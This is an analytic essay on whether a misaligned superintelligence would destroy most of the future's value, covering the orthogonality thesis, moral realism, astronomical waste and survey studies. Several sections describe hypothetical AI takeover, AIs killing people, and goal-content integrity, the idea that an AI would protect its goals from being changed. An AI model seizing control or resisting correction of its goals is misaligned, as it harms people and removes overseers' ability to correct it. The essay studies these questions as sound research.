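# Would a misaligned superintelligence destroy most of the value of the future?

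## The claim and the standards for judging it

A misaligned superintelligence is a possible future AI system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work and pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that if such a system gained control of the world, the future would lose almost all the value it could have had. Much of the concern about AI risk rests on that claim. It covers what would happen across billions of galaxies over billions of years, as well as the fate of people now living. It is also partly a claim about what is good, so two people could agree on what the AI would do and still disagree about how much value would be lost.

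A *superintelligence* here means an AI that could outperform every living person at nearly all mental work, including planning and invention, as a chess engine does in chess alone. It would design better drugs than the best chemists and plan better military campaigns than the best generals.

An AI is *misaligned* if its final goals differ from those its makers intended or would endorse. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of an AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. The company profits for a while. Then the AI gathers enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harm everyone else.

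A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI's final goal is to maximise the number of tiny titanium cubes. Building mines, power stations and rockets would be instrumental goals.

*Takeover* means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains lasting control over what happens on Earth and beyond. It would be a takeover, for example, if AIs running the power grids, factories and armies stopped taking orders and nobody could ever make them resume. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, usefully excludes power that AIs obtained by trading with humans in deals the AIs largely kept.

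### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of AI catastrophe often fail to distinguish three claims: that everyone would die, that humans would lose control, and that the future would contain almost nothing of value. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc notes that a paper on how humanity might survive AI appears to equate "existential risk" from AI with AI that "destroys humanity". Svarc then adopts the same usage, while counting some disasters short of extinction as existential. This looseness is harmless for many purposes, but it is a serious problem when judging value, because each claim can be true while the next is false.

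Humans could go extinct without losing control of the future. The last generation might build machines that share its aims, tell them what to do with the stars, and then die in a pandemic. Human choices would still steer the future, much as a will determines what happens to an estate.

Loss of control need not involve any killing. AI Impacts, a research group, describes a route on which AI speeds events up until human decisions stop making a difference. It rightly treats whether the resulting future would be bad by human lights as a separate question, since people might lose control to AIs that went on to fill the galaxies with lives most of us would admire. Even a hostile takeover might leave survivors, because taking control does not logically require killing everyone. Redwood Research puts the chance of literal human extinction, given a takeover by misaligned AIs, at about 25%, and expects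 about half of the people then living to die. These numbers are guesses from notes that their author calls low-effort.

Humans could also waste the future while alive and in charge. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, describes several ways this could happen. For example, a society might never leave its own solar system, or it might create vast numbers of digital beings and treat them as property. Showing that a superintelligence would kill everyone, or that it would spare everyone, would therefore not by itself establish whether the future would lose its value.

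### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. The AI's final goals are not ours.
2. The AI gains lasting control.
3. It reshapes the reachable universe to serve those goals.
4. A universe shaped for those goals contains little of value.

Therefore the future loses most of its value.

Grace outlines the standard case for AI risk more compactly, combining premises 1 and 4 into the single claim that superhuman AIs would want outcomes "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". It helps to separate the two premises, because a person may well accept that an AI's goals would differ from ours but deny that the difference would matter much.

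Premise 1 depends on whether greater intelligence would bring better goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, it would not, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Those who disagree sometimes point to the abolition of slavery as evidence that agents improve morally as they learn. Premise 1 also depends on what goals AI systems acquire from their training.

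Premise 2 is a supposition. The question of value assumes that someone builds such an AI and that it wins. The probability of each is a separate question.

The usual argument for premise 3 is that a thorough maximiser has a use for every resource, including those in other galaxies. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they conflict when energy runs short and each person needs the energy the other is using. An AI that maximises something without limit would compete with everyone else for resources in the same way. But not every system with goals is like this. An agent that cares only about winning its current timed chess game has no reason to spend the game accumulating resources, and Grace argues that many useful AIs might push towards an outcome without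 seeking every means to it.

Premise 3 is more likely to hold for an AI that takes over than for one picked at random, since a system with short-lived or modest goals has less to gain from seizing the world. But the premise could still be false. Redwood Research notes that an AI might dislike change or have no interest in rapid industrial growth. It might also leave some part of the universe alone, and the part that matters most to us is Earth. The main test of this premise is whether the AI would spare humans and how much of the future's value that would save.

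The argument depends most on premise 4. The main support for this premise is value fragility, the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong goals would lose most of its value, which Yudkowsky put forward in *Value is Fragile* (2009). However, a civilisation of AIs might be valuable in itself, which would count against the premise. The conclusion also depends on how the AI's future compares with the one humans would have made. Some critics reject the whole argument because they think the fear behind it comes from ignorance of the technology or of minds in general.

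### Why the stakes are cosmic

The "future" in this claim includes far more than the next few centuries on Earth. The reasoning goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which tried to estimate how many lives an advanced civilisation could support if it spread through space.

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars. With mature technology, computers around each star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and running one human mind takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, Bostrom also gave a count that assumes ten billion biological humans around each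 star. The loss is then still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing risk matters more than speed, though they look like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would lose about one per cent of a billion-year future, whereas a disaster that prevents settlement would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years. This reasoning holds on any view that does not give a person's good less weight because many others are also doing well or because it comes later, so it does not require utilitarianism, the view that only the sum of welfare matters. Bostrom adds that these conditions need only hold for some significant part of what one values.

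*Astronomical waste*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that many authors now use the phrase for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delay. This change in usage makes it easy to miss a gap in the argument. Bostrom compared a settled universe with an unsettled one, but after a takeover the stars might well be in use by a descendant of human technology. His comparison doesn't show whether that use would be worth anything, so Premise 4 has to settle the question.

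The Virgo Supercluster is only a small corner of what lies within reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the limit. Space between galaxy groups is stretching, and on the standard cosmological model the stretching accelerates, so a light signal that leaves Earth today makes less and less headway towards the galaxies in front of it. Its total range, in present-day distances, is

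R = ∫ c dt / a(t),

where c is the speed of light, a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to its scale now, and the integral runs from today into the endless future. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, the integral stays finite. Ord gets 16.5 billion light years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) has 16.6. Within that radius, the *reachable universe*, lie about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. More than 95% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe are already out of reach for ever.

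Ships would travel slower than light, and the volume they could reach is proportional to the cube of their speed, so at a tenth of light speed they could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could. *Losing the Future* gives a figure of a few billion galaxies, about what ships at half the speed of light could reach. Two cautions apply to all such numbers, though neither reduces the stakes to anything near the scale of a single planet. Ord warns that the numbers would need recalculating if the expansion of the universe turned out not to accelerate. Bostrom observes that the larger the region, the less sure anyone can be that another civilisation will not have settled parts of it first.

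### Who counts, and how much

Saying that a future has lost "most of its value" requires a scale, and MacAskill and Moorhouse define one using gambles. They assign 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and 0 to human extinction with no morally valuable successor. Another future has value p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. If a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than some future, that future has lost more than half of the possible value. Values can also be negative, since a universe of misery is worse than an empty one.

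The best feasible future is a demanding standard. MacAskill thinks that humanity, if it survives, should expect a future less than a tenth as good. The value lost in a takeover is the difference between its outcome and the future people would otherwise have had. That difference could be much smaller than the gap between the takeover's outcome and the best feasible future.

The scale leaves open what makes a future better or worse, and people apply at least four standards. The narrowest counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom considers a similar standard, under which extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut short about six billion lives, the world population he assumed, by an average of 40 years. That would be a huge disaster, but in the same broad range as world poverty or disease. The loss would be greater if some people alive today might live long enough to share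 in the settlement of space. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, and even a small chance of billions of years of good life is worth a great deal to the person who has it.

A second standard is human values on reflection, meaning what people would want for the future if they knew more and thought about it for longer. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, may prefer to speak of the correct moral view, and MacAskill remarks that most of the discussion translates easily between the two framings. Grace points out that different people would probably reach different conclusions on reflection, and that even one person might, depending on chance events along the way. Human values on reflection therefore cover a range, and the same future can meet the standard for some people but not for others.

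The third standard is total welfare, counted impartially across all moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake), whether human, animal or machine. It doesn't specify what welfare is. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the main accounts: pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or possessing goods such as knowledge and friendship. Mostly the same things are good for humans today on all three accounts, but if minds can be designed to order, the best universe could be entirely different on each.

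The *cosmopolitan standard* counts the flourishing of any mind, however unlike ours. It resembles the third standard, but *Losing the Future* describes a case where the two differ. In it, the galaxies hold endless copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much as it can for ever. If welfare is pleasure, this may be the best possible outcome. But it contains very little flourishing, which includes things like discovery and attachment to others.

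Each standard comes in two forms. On a *linear standard*, twice as much of a good thing is twice as good, without limit. On a *bounded standard*, extra good things add less and less value, up to a ceiling. A simple bounded rule is v = x / (x + k), where v is value, x is the amount of good, and k is the amount of good at which value reaches half its ceiling. Under this rule, the answer to the report's question depends almost entirely on k.

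### Three futures

Three imagined outcomes of a takeover bring out the differences.

In the first, an AI converts all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Everyone is dead and there are no minds anywhere.

In the second, the AI leaves Earth to humans and uses everything else for something neither good nor bad. Life on Earth is much like what MacAskill and Moorhouse call common-sense utopia, a society of happy and free people without war or poverty, except that nobody may leave Earth.

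In the third scenario, the AIs kill everyone now alive and then build a civilisation across the reachable universe. Its members are conscious and differ from one another, and their lives go well by their own standards and by any impartial measure of welfare.

The table gives the loss in each case relative to the best feasible future on the same standard. In the bounded rows, the assumed ceiling on value is so low that one flourishing planet nearly reaches it.

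| Standard | Form | Universe of paperclips | Earth left to humans | AI civilisation without humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Linear | Total | Near-total | Total |
| People now alive | Bounded | Total | Small | Total |
| Human values on reflection | Linear | Total | Near-total | Depends whose values |
| Human values on reflection | Bounded | Total | Small | Depends whose values |
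| Welfare of all minds | Linear | Total | Near-total | Small |
| Welfare of all minds | Bounded | Total | Small | Small |
| Cosmopolitan | Linear | Total | Near-total | Small |
| Cosmopolitan | Bounded | Total | Small | Small |

A future full of paperclips would not be valuable by any standard, unless the AI that makes them had a welfare of its own. The case would then begin to resemble the third one.

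With Earth left to humans, the verdict follows the form of the standard. Take 10²² as the number of reachable stars and count Earth's society as one star's worth of good. On a linear standard the second future has a value of about 10⁻²², which is hard to tell apart from zero. Under the bounded rule with k at a tenth of a star's worth, the value is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. Raise k to a trillion stars and it drops to about 10⁻¹². Even the interests of people now alive split in this way. Divided among eight billion people, the reachable universe comes to more than a trillion stars each, and whether anyone loses by not having them depends on whether a person could turn such wealth into a better life. Bostrom leaves that open: Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people of modest means, but future technology might find new ways to convert resources into well-being. (Anyone who prizes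 self-government for its own sake will mark the second future down further, in every row.)

Both forms have awkward consequences. A linear standard ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above the certainty of common-sense utopia, and most people find that hard to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that on most bounded views, too, a good life on Earth would fall far short of the best future. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains a great many other civilisations, then whatever happens in our part changes the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over so small a range, so the bounded standard behaves like a linear one and Earth's share is again tiny. A bounded view avoids this result only if its ceiling applies solely to the difference that Earth-originating civilisation makes. Someone who finds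 the second future acceptable is probably relying on a view of this kind. Such a view can prefer one option to another even though the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

The second future is also fragile in a way the table does not show, because it assumes that the AI's share of the universe contains nothing bad. On a bounded view that totals goods and bads separately and caps only the goods, even one part in 10²² of suffering among the stars can keep a future from being mostly great.

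The verdict on the AI civilisation depends far more on whose good counts than on whether the standard is linear or bounded. For a person who cares only about those now living, eight billion people are killed and nothing makes up for it. On either impartial standard, the killings are a terrible crime but barely change the total. Human values on reflection fall somewhere between these views, and different people might reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky agrees with the cosmopolitan that such a future could be good. In *Value is Fragile*, he gives a galaxy of strange beings with lives no human could understand as an example of things going right. He disagrees about how likely this is, because he thinks an AI without a detailed inheritance from human values would almost certainly produce something much closer to the paperclips.

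## Whether greater intelligence would bring better goals

Yudkowsky expects an outcome close to the paperclip scenario, and so assumes that a highly intelligent mind could still want paperclips. Many people doubt this. They think any AI intelligent enough to take over the world would also realize that paperclips are not worth having. If they are right, premise 1 might be true at first but soon become false, because the AI would reason its way to better goals.

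### The orthogonality thesis, weak and strong

The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines one AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

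Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, gives two narrower versions. The first is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The second is that, among machines people could actually build, high intelligence puts very little constraint on what a machine's goals could be.

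Both versions are about what could happen, but discussions of AI risk tend to turn them into a claim about what will happen, that an AI's intelligence tells us almost nothing about the goals it will have. If 999 of every thousand superintelligences turned out kind, the weak form of the thesis, that such minds are possible, would still be true, but the strong form would be false. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the weak form and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI look more likely than it should.

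The weak form is hard to reject. One of Armstrong's arguments uses an oracle, an imagined superintelligence that only answers questions about what would follow from various actions. If the oracle were connected to a modest AI whose goal is to maximise paperclips, that AI could ask which of its options leads to the most paperclips and take it. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks this is impossible must hold that nobody could ever build the oracle, or that it would stop working when used by an AI with the wrong goal.

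The case for the strong form is weaker. The process that produces superintelligence might lead to only some kinds of goals, and Armstrong concedes that the arguments count less against this possibility than against the idea that every superintelligence would converge on the same few goals. Convergence is harder to defend because designers with selfish or cruel aims would try to prevent it, and they would have to fail every time.

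Premise 1 requires that an AI that came out of training with bad goals would usually keep them as it grew more intelligent. This claim falls between the two forms. It is not enough that a highly intelligent AI could have bad goals, since a one-in-a-thousand exception would not justify expecting the worst. But the premise could hold even if intelligence were a fairly good sign of decent goals in general, because greater intelligence might still do little to correct an AI that already had the wrong ones.

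### The argument from moral realism

The most direct argument that it would not keep them runs:

1. There are moral truths, as moral realists hold.
2. A superintelligence would come to know these truths.
3. Knowing them would motivate it.
4. That motive would prevail over its other goals.

Therefore a superintelligence would act morally, whatever it wanted at the start.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is a mathematician who defends the orthogonality thesis. He doubts that the combination is true but accepts that it would defeat most of his reasoning if it were.

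**Moral truths.** Leonard Dung's paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, which defends the thesis, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards its denial. If realism is false, the argument fails, because an AI might still know exactly what humans value but would have no further moral truth to discover.

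For their argument to work, realists also need an act's wrongness to give any agent a reason not to do it. Häggström imagines an AI that cares only about winning at Go. If "wrong" just meant "forbidden by the Ten Commandments", the AI could easily work out that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about the commandments.

**Knowledge.** A superintelligence would be better at moral philosophy than any philosopher, so if reasoning can find moral truths, it would seem well placed to find them. But Bostrom suggests that an agent could plan flawlessly and still lack some faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. Moral reasoning also has to start from some beliefs. Because a set of moral beliefs can be consistent but false, an agent that started with false ones might refine them indefinitely without meeting a contradiction. Still, most moral realists believe that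 humans have learned some moral truths, and it would be odd if something far more capable could not.

**Motivation.** Hume held that a belief, even one about what would be good, moves nobody to act without an accompanying desire. Kant held that more rational beings would see more clearly what is right and be more strongly moved to do it. *Moral internalism* is the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, and *externalism* is the denial of that view. In the survey that Dung cites, 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism.

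Externalists point to the amoralist, who understands morality very well, and may even teach it, but feels no motivation to act on it. Psychopaths may be real examples. A strict internalist has to reply that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" does not sincerely judge that it is, and is only using "wrong" as other people use it.

Dung turns this reply against the argument from realism. Suppose a superintelligence explains perfectly why killing is wrong and then makes everyone into paperclips. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it implies only that the machine never made a genuine one, not that such a machine is impossible. The machine would be just as dangerous, because an AI's behaviour does not depend on what we call its thoughts.

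The argument that a superintelligence would learn what is right and therefore be motivated to do it faces a difficulty however moral knowledge is defined. If having moral knowledge includes being moved by it, a superintelligence might lack that knowledge no matter how well it answered ethical questions. Otherwise, it could have all moral knowledge and still not care about acting on it.

Dung's reply works best against internalists who settle the question by definition. A follower of Kant can say that failing to care is an error of reasoning, like accepting the premises of a proof and refusing its conclusion, and that a superintelligence would not make such errors. Bostrom has a better answer to this argument. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony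 next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be superb at predicting and planning. An AI might likewise be deeply irrational and still take over the world. The Kantian would need to show that nobody could build such an AI, and neither Kant's view nor the survey figures establish that.

A moral belief can motivate someone without motivating them enough to act on it. Someone may sincerely believe that they ought to give half their income to the poor, feel a twinge of guilt, and still buy a new car. Many internalists accept that moral motivation can be overridden in this way, or hold that it arises only in people who are psychologically normal or rational in practice. This is enough for Bostrom's argument, because even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI with a strong enough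 standing desire for paperclips would keep making them.

If every step of this argument holds, the AI will do what is truly right, but that might surprise us. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. The AI would then rearrange as much matter as it could into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for this, so everyone would die, and whether the future was good would again depend on whose good counts. A future shaped by a morally perfect superintelligence would therefore not be worthless, but we could still have reason to fear it.

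### Whether "intelligence" means two things

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for AI risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two different senses. People who argue that a superintelligence would escape human control imagine it having *general* intelligence, like a human's but much better at everything. When they argue that it could have any goal, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

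Müller and Cannon argue that using a single meaning of "intelligence" would not fix the argument either. A purely instrumental AI might never be dangerous. A chess program is far better at chess than any human, but it has no information about anything beyond the board, so it cannot plan to seize the power supply. To become a threat, it would have to consider the world outside the game. But humans use this same ability when they ask whether a game is worth playing. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that it is better to lose this battle.

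Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. On the usual account, the program can realise that it will not win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit on its insight arbitrary.

Häggström answers that there is no such line, because the program can consider any thought that a human can. But it may not accept the thought, and intelligence makes some propositions harder to accept, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "more important to the program", then nothing is more important than winning, and the program rejects the idea that something else is because it is intelligent. Dung similarly answers that a superintelligence could certainly reconsider its goals but might have no motive to change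 them.

Both replies succeed against the charge of ambiguity. General intelligence lets an AI ask whether its goal is good, but it doesn't supply the standard for answering. Müller and Cannon consider an AI that has moral insight but no moral motivation. They object mainly that defenders of the risk argument would have to argue for this possibility instead of assuming it. This objection is fair, and it leads back to the dispute between Hume and Kant.

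The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it switched, its final goal could never have been paperclips. He later acknowledged that this reply is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a final goal that does not change when the AI reflects on it.

### Whether moral learning is part of learning

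Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, makes the more empirical proposal that ethics and intelligence may develop from the same general capacities. Infants have to model the people around them to predict anything important in their world, and they learn early that others have aims and can hold false beliefs. In Railton's view, the same capacities for modelling and evaluating also let children notice when someone is being harmed or cheated. If an AI learned in a comparable way, its ethical sensitivity would not be the separate component that people often picture, and nobody could remove it without damaging the AI's ability to solve problems.

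Some of the evidence comes from people who lack that sensitivity. Railton cites research in which psychopaths show serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, contrary to their popular image as cool and calculating. He accepts that manipulative, "Machiavellian" people can be intelligent and successful, but they succeed by exploiting communities that others maintain. In experiments on trust, such people tend to play the selfish strategy that is optimal in simple economic theory, while no known human community generally plays that way. Railton concludes that superintelligent machines ought to see humans as more valuable as partners than as victims.

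Railton's argument challenges the strong form of the thesis. As Dung notes, it is strictly compatible with the claim that immoral superintelligences are possible, because Railton is describing what tends to develop. Dung again replies that skill at moral thinking is separate from final goals. This reply is less convincing here than against Müller and Cannon, because Railton's idea of sensitivity includes responding appropriately to other people's interests, as well as knowing about them. Dung is more convincing when he asks for proof that problem-solving ability requires particular goals. Engineers can use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results, to train a system to pursue almost any score they choose. Dung admits that nobody knows whether this would hold for a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

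Evidence from humans is also a poor guide to an AI takeover. Psychopathy is a disorder of the human brain, and damage that impairs both empathy and self-control in a person is weak evidence about a machine that never had the human form of either. An agent gains from cooperation only if it needs partners, and an AI that could run a million copies of itself might cooperate with those copies instead of with humans. Bostrom warns that an agent that behaves well only because it benefits from doing so would stop as soon as it expected to do better by destroying us.

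There is a simpler argument from human experience, which Dung, in a short summary of the paper, credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: very few great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis. Heisenberg was a striking exception. Perhaps intelligence helped the others to see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of those who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they hardly needed unusual insight. Armstrong lists eminent scientists of every moral character, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme, and the physicist Philipp Lenard, an ardent Nazi. Even a solid correlation among humans would show only what intelligence does for creatures who mostly care about others to begin with. (The abolition of slavery raises the same question about whole societies.)

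### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent is more likely to achieve its current goals if it still has them later, which gives an AI a reason to keep its goals. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*.

Dung explains this with football. Suppose you want your team to win. If your goal changed, you might join the other side, and your team would then be less likely to win. Judged by the goal you have now, the change is a bad idea. An AI with final goal G can make the same comparison before it edits itself. It keeps G whenever

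E[G | keep G] > E[G | switch to another goal],

where E[G | ...] is how fully the AI expects G to be achieved in each case. The AI uses G on both sides. If G is to have as many paperclips as possible, the AI compares numbers of paperclips, and the merits of the new goal never enter into it.

In unusual cases, an agent can serve its current goal better by changing it. Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser captured by a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems. The stronger AI offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser should accept, because it wants paperclips. Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that trading partners could trust it, for example, or because it already wanted to become compassionate. It might also discard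 part of a goal if storing that part would use more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

These exceptions are all consistent with a clear final goal. The argument is much weaker for an agent without one. A football player, for example, may want his team to win because his friends are on it, because he enjoys playing, or for no reason he could state. If his friends moved to another club, he might happily follow them, and it would be hard to say whether his goal had changed or he had found out what it was. Bostrom thinks humans often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are. People also have conflicting goals, and may give one up to reduce the conflict. Some people who do not particularly like children decide to have one, knowing they will come to love it for its own sake.

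An AI could be like this too. If its goals were vague, E[G | ...] would have no definite value, and the best choice might depend on how G was made precise. If two of its goals conflicted, protecting one might mean sacrificing the other. An AI still in training may not yet have a settled goal to protect, or be able to stop its trainers from changing the goals it has. If an AI wanted, among other things, to do whatever is really worth doing, it would welcome a good argument for changing its goals. The argument applies best to a finished, capable agent that knows what it wants, and does little to explain how such an agent would get its goals.

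If an AI's goals can drift towards kindness, they can also drift away from it, so none of this shows that they would improve. Armstrong asks why people who expect reflection to change an AI's goals so rarely expect them to change in many different directions. Häggström suggests a middle possibility, in which goals might settle at one of several stable points, depending on where they started. Reflection would then improve some AIs and make others worse.

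### Why the contrary intuition is so common

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested whether ordinary people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They ran nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants, most of them British, and registered their plans before collecting data. In most of the later studies, each participant read about either a man named Tom or a machine named OmegaAI.

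In a study of 695 people, some participants learned that experts had rated a man named Tom or a machine named OmegaAI as extremely high in intelligence, and others learned that the rating was very low. Participants expected the highly intelligent man and machine to be more moral, and the difference in intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in their answers.

One might suspect that these people meant only that a clever machine would understand moral rules. Two further studies separated that from caring about them. Myers and Everett told participants that intelligence meant nothing more than the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever the goals were. They then asked about moral competence, such as knowing the norms and predicting harm, and about moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and to be fair. Among 353 people, the level of intelligence accounted for 50% of the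 variation in expected competence and 16% of the variation in expected motivation. In a study of 362 people, participants rated an agent of very low intelligence and then rated it again after a breakthrough had made it superhuman. They now expected more moral motivation from both agents, with an effect size of 1.07 for the machine and 0.56 for the man. (Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.)

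The final study asked 365 people directly how the increase in intelligence would affect each trait, and they answered with a slider. They expected it to raise moral motivation about as much in the machine as in the man. They also expected the machine to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Results on danger varied across the nine studies, so the studies don't show that people simply think smart machines are safe.

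These experiments can't show whether the orthogonality thesis is true, and the participants were judging short descriptions instead of real systems. Some may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make it moral. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI models currently tend to match human moral judgements better, though they credit this to deliberate safety training. But the studies do give a reason to discount the feeling that a superintelligence would surely realise its goals were wrong, because people have that feeling even when all they know about a machine is that it is good at achieving its goals.

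### Putting numbers on the steps

Moral realism is only the first of four steps in the argument against premise 1. The chance that all four hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. Giving moral realism a 50% chance therefore does not imply that premise 1 is about 50% likely to fail.

Take 50% for moral truths and 80% for a superintelligence coming to know them. For motivation, the survey figure of 41% for internalism is too high. Dung points out that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the share of internalists among realists should be lower. And internalism as a claim about words would not be enough, since the argument needs moral learning to produce a motive in a mind that had none. A guess of 30% is fairly generous. Give the motive an even chance of prevailing over the AI's other goals,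 and the result is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06.

So the chance that intelligence alone corrects the AI's goals by this route would be 6%. Other people will assign different probabilities, and the table shows how the result changes if one step is treated as certain and the other probabilities stay the same.

| Step | Starting estimate | Result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist | 50% | 12% |
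| A superintelligence would know them | 80% | 7.5% |
| Knowing them would motivate it | 30% | 20% |
| The motive would prevail | 50% | 12% |

The motivation step matters most. With the other estimates fixed, the result is a fifth of the probability assigned to this step. A follower of Hume who puts it at 5% gets a result of 1%, and a follower of Kant who puts it at 90% gets 18%. Proving moral realism would support the hopeful view less than proving Kant right about motivation. Someone who gives moral realism a 50% probability cannot get a result above 50%, however confident they are about everything else.

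The 6% estimate excludes Railton's route, which does not depend on moral realism, so a reader who finds that route plausible would need a higher figure. It also excludes the chance that the AI has good goals for some reason other than its intelligence, most likely its training.

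## What the abolition of slavery shows about moral progress

People who expect a superintelligence to outgrow bad goals often cite the abolition of slavery. Most societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, but over the past two centuries every country has outlawed it. If people turned against slavery because they knew more than their ancestors, knowledge seems to make agents morally better. A superintelligence would know far more than any human, so on this argument it should treat us well even if its makers gave it the wrong goals.

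This argument holds only if growing knowledge ended slavery and would have the same effect on a mind that isn't human and has nobody to fear.

### The case that knowledge makes agents better

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall makes the boldest version of the argument in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007). Forty thousand years ago, people lived in tribes of a few hundred that were almost constantly at war. Human genes have hardly changed since then, but continent-sized societies now live in relative peace. Hall concludes that people have improved "mostly because we have gotten smarter", by which he means that they have better ideas. He thinks ethics is a body of knowledge that grows as science does, and that wrongdoing is largely ignorance. He argues that cheating benefits the cheater only in the short run, and that smarter agents are more likely to notice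 this.

Hall also thinks slavery remained stable for centuries because humans evolved to defer to rank. In Hall's account, this instinct evolved because in a famine, a group that let its weakest members starve would outlast one that divided too little food equally. The instinct can make people obey authority against their conscience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, ordinary people gave strangers what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Hall thinks an AI built from human ideas, but without the instincts humans inherited from animals, could be more moral than its makers.

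One of Hall's serious warnings is that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, which could remove the pressure to return favours. A takeover is an extreme example of such a gap, so his exception covers the situation in which people most need his argument to work.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role. Someone who has to justify his conduct to others can't just say that it benefits him, because that gives them no reason to accept it. He has to appeal to something impartial. Once he has done so within his own tribe, he will struggle to explain why the principle applies only to its members. His *moral circle*, the set of beings he treats as moral patients, therefore tends to grow. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses this idea to explain part of the long decline in violence. He suggests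 that the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores reflects better abstract reasoning, which helps people see past their own point of view.

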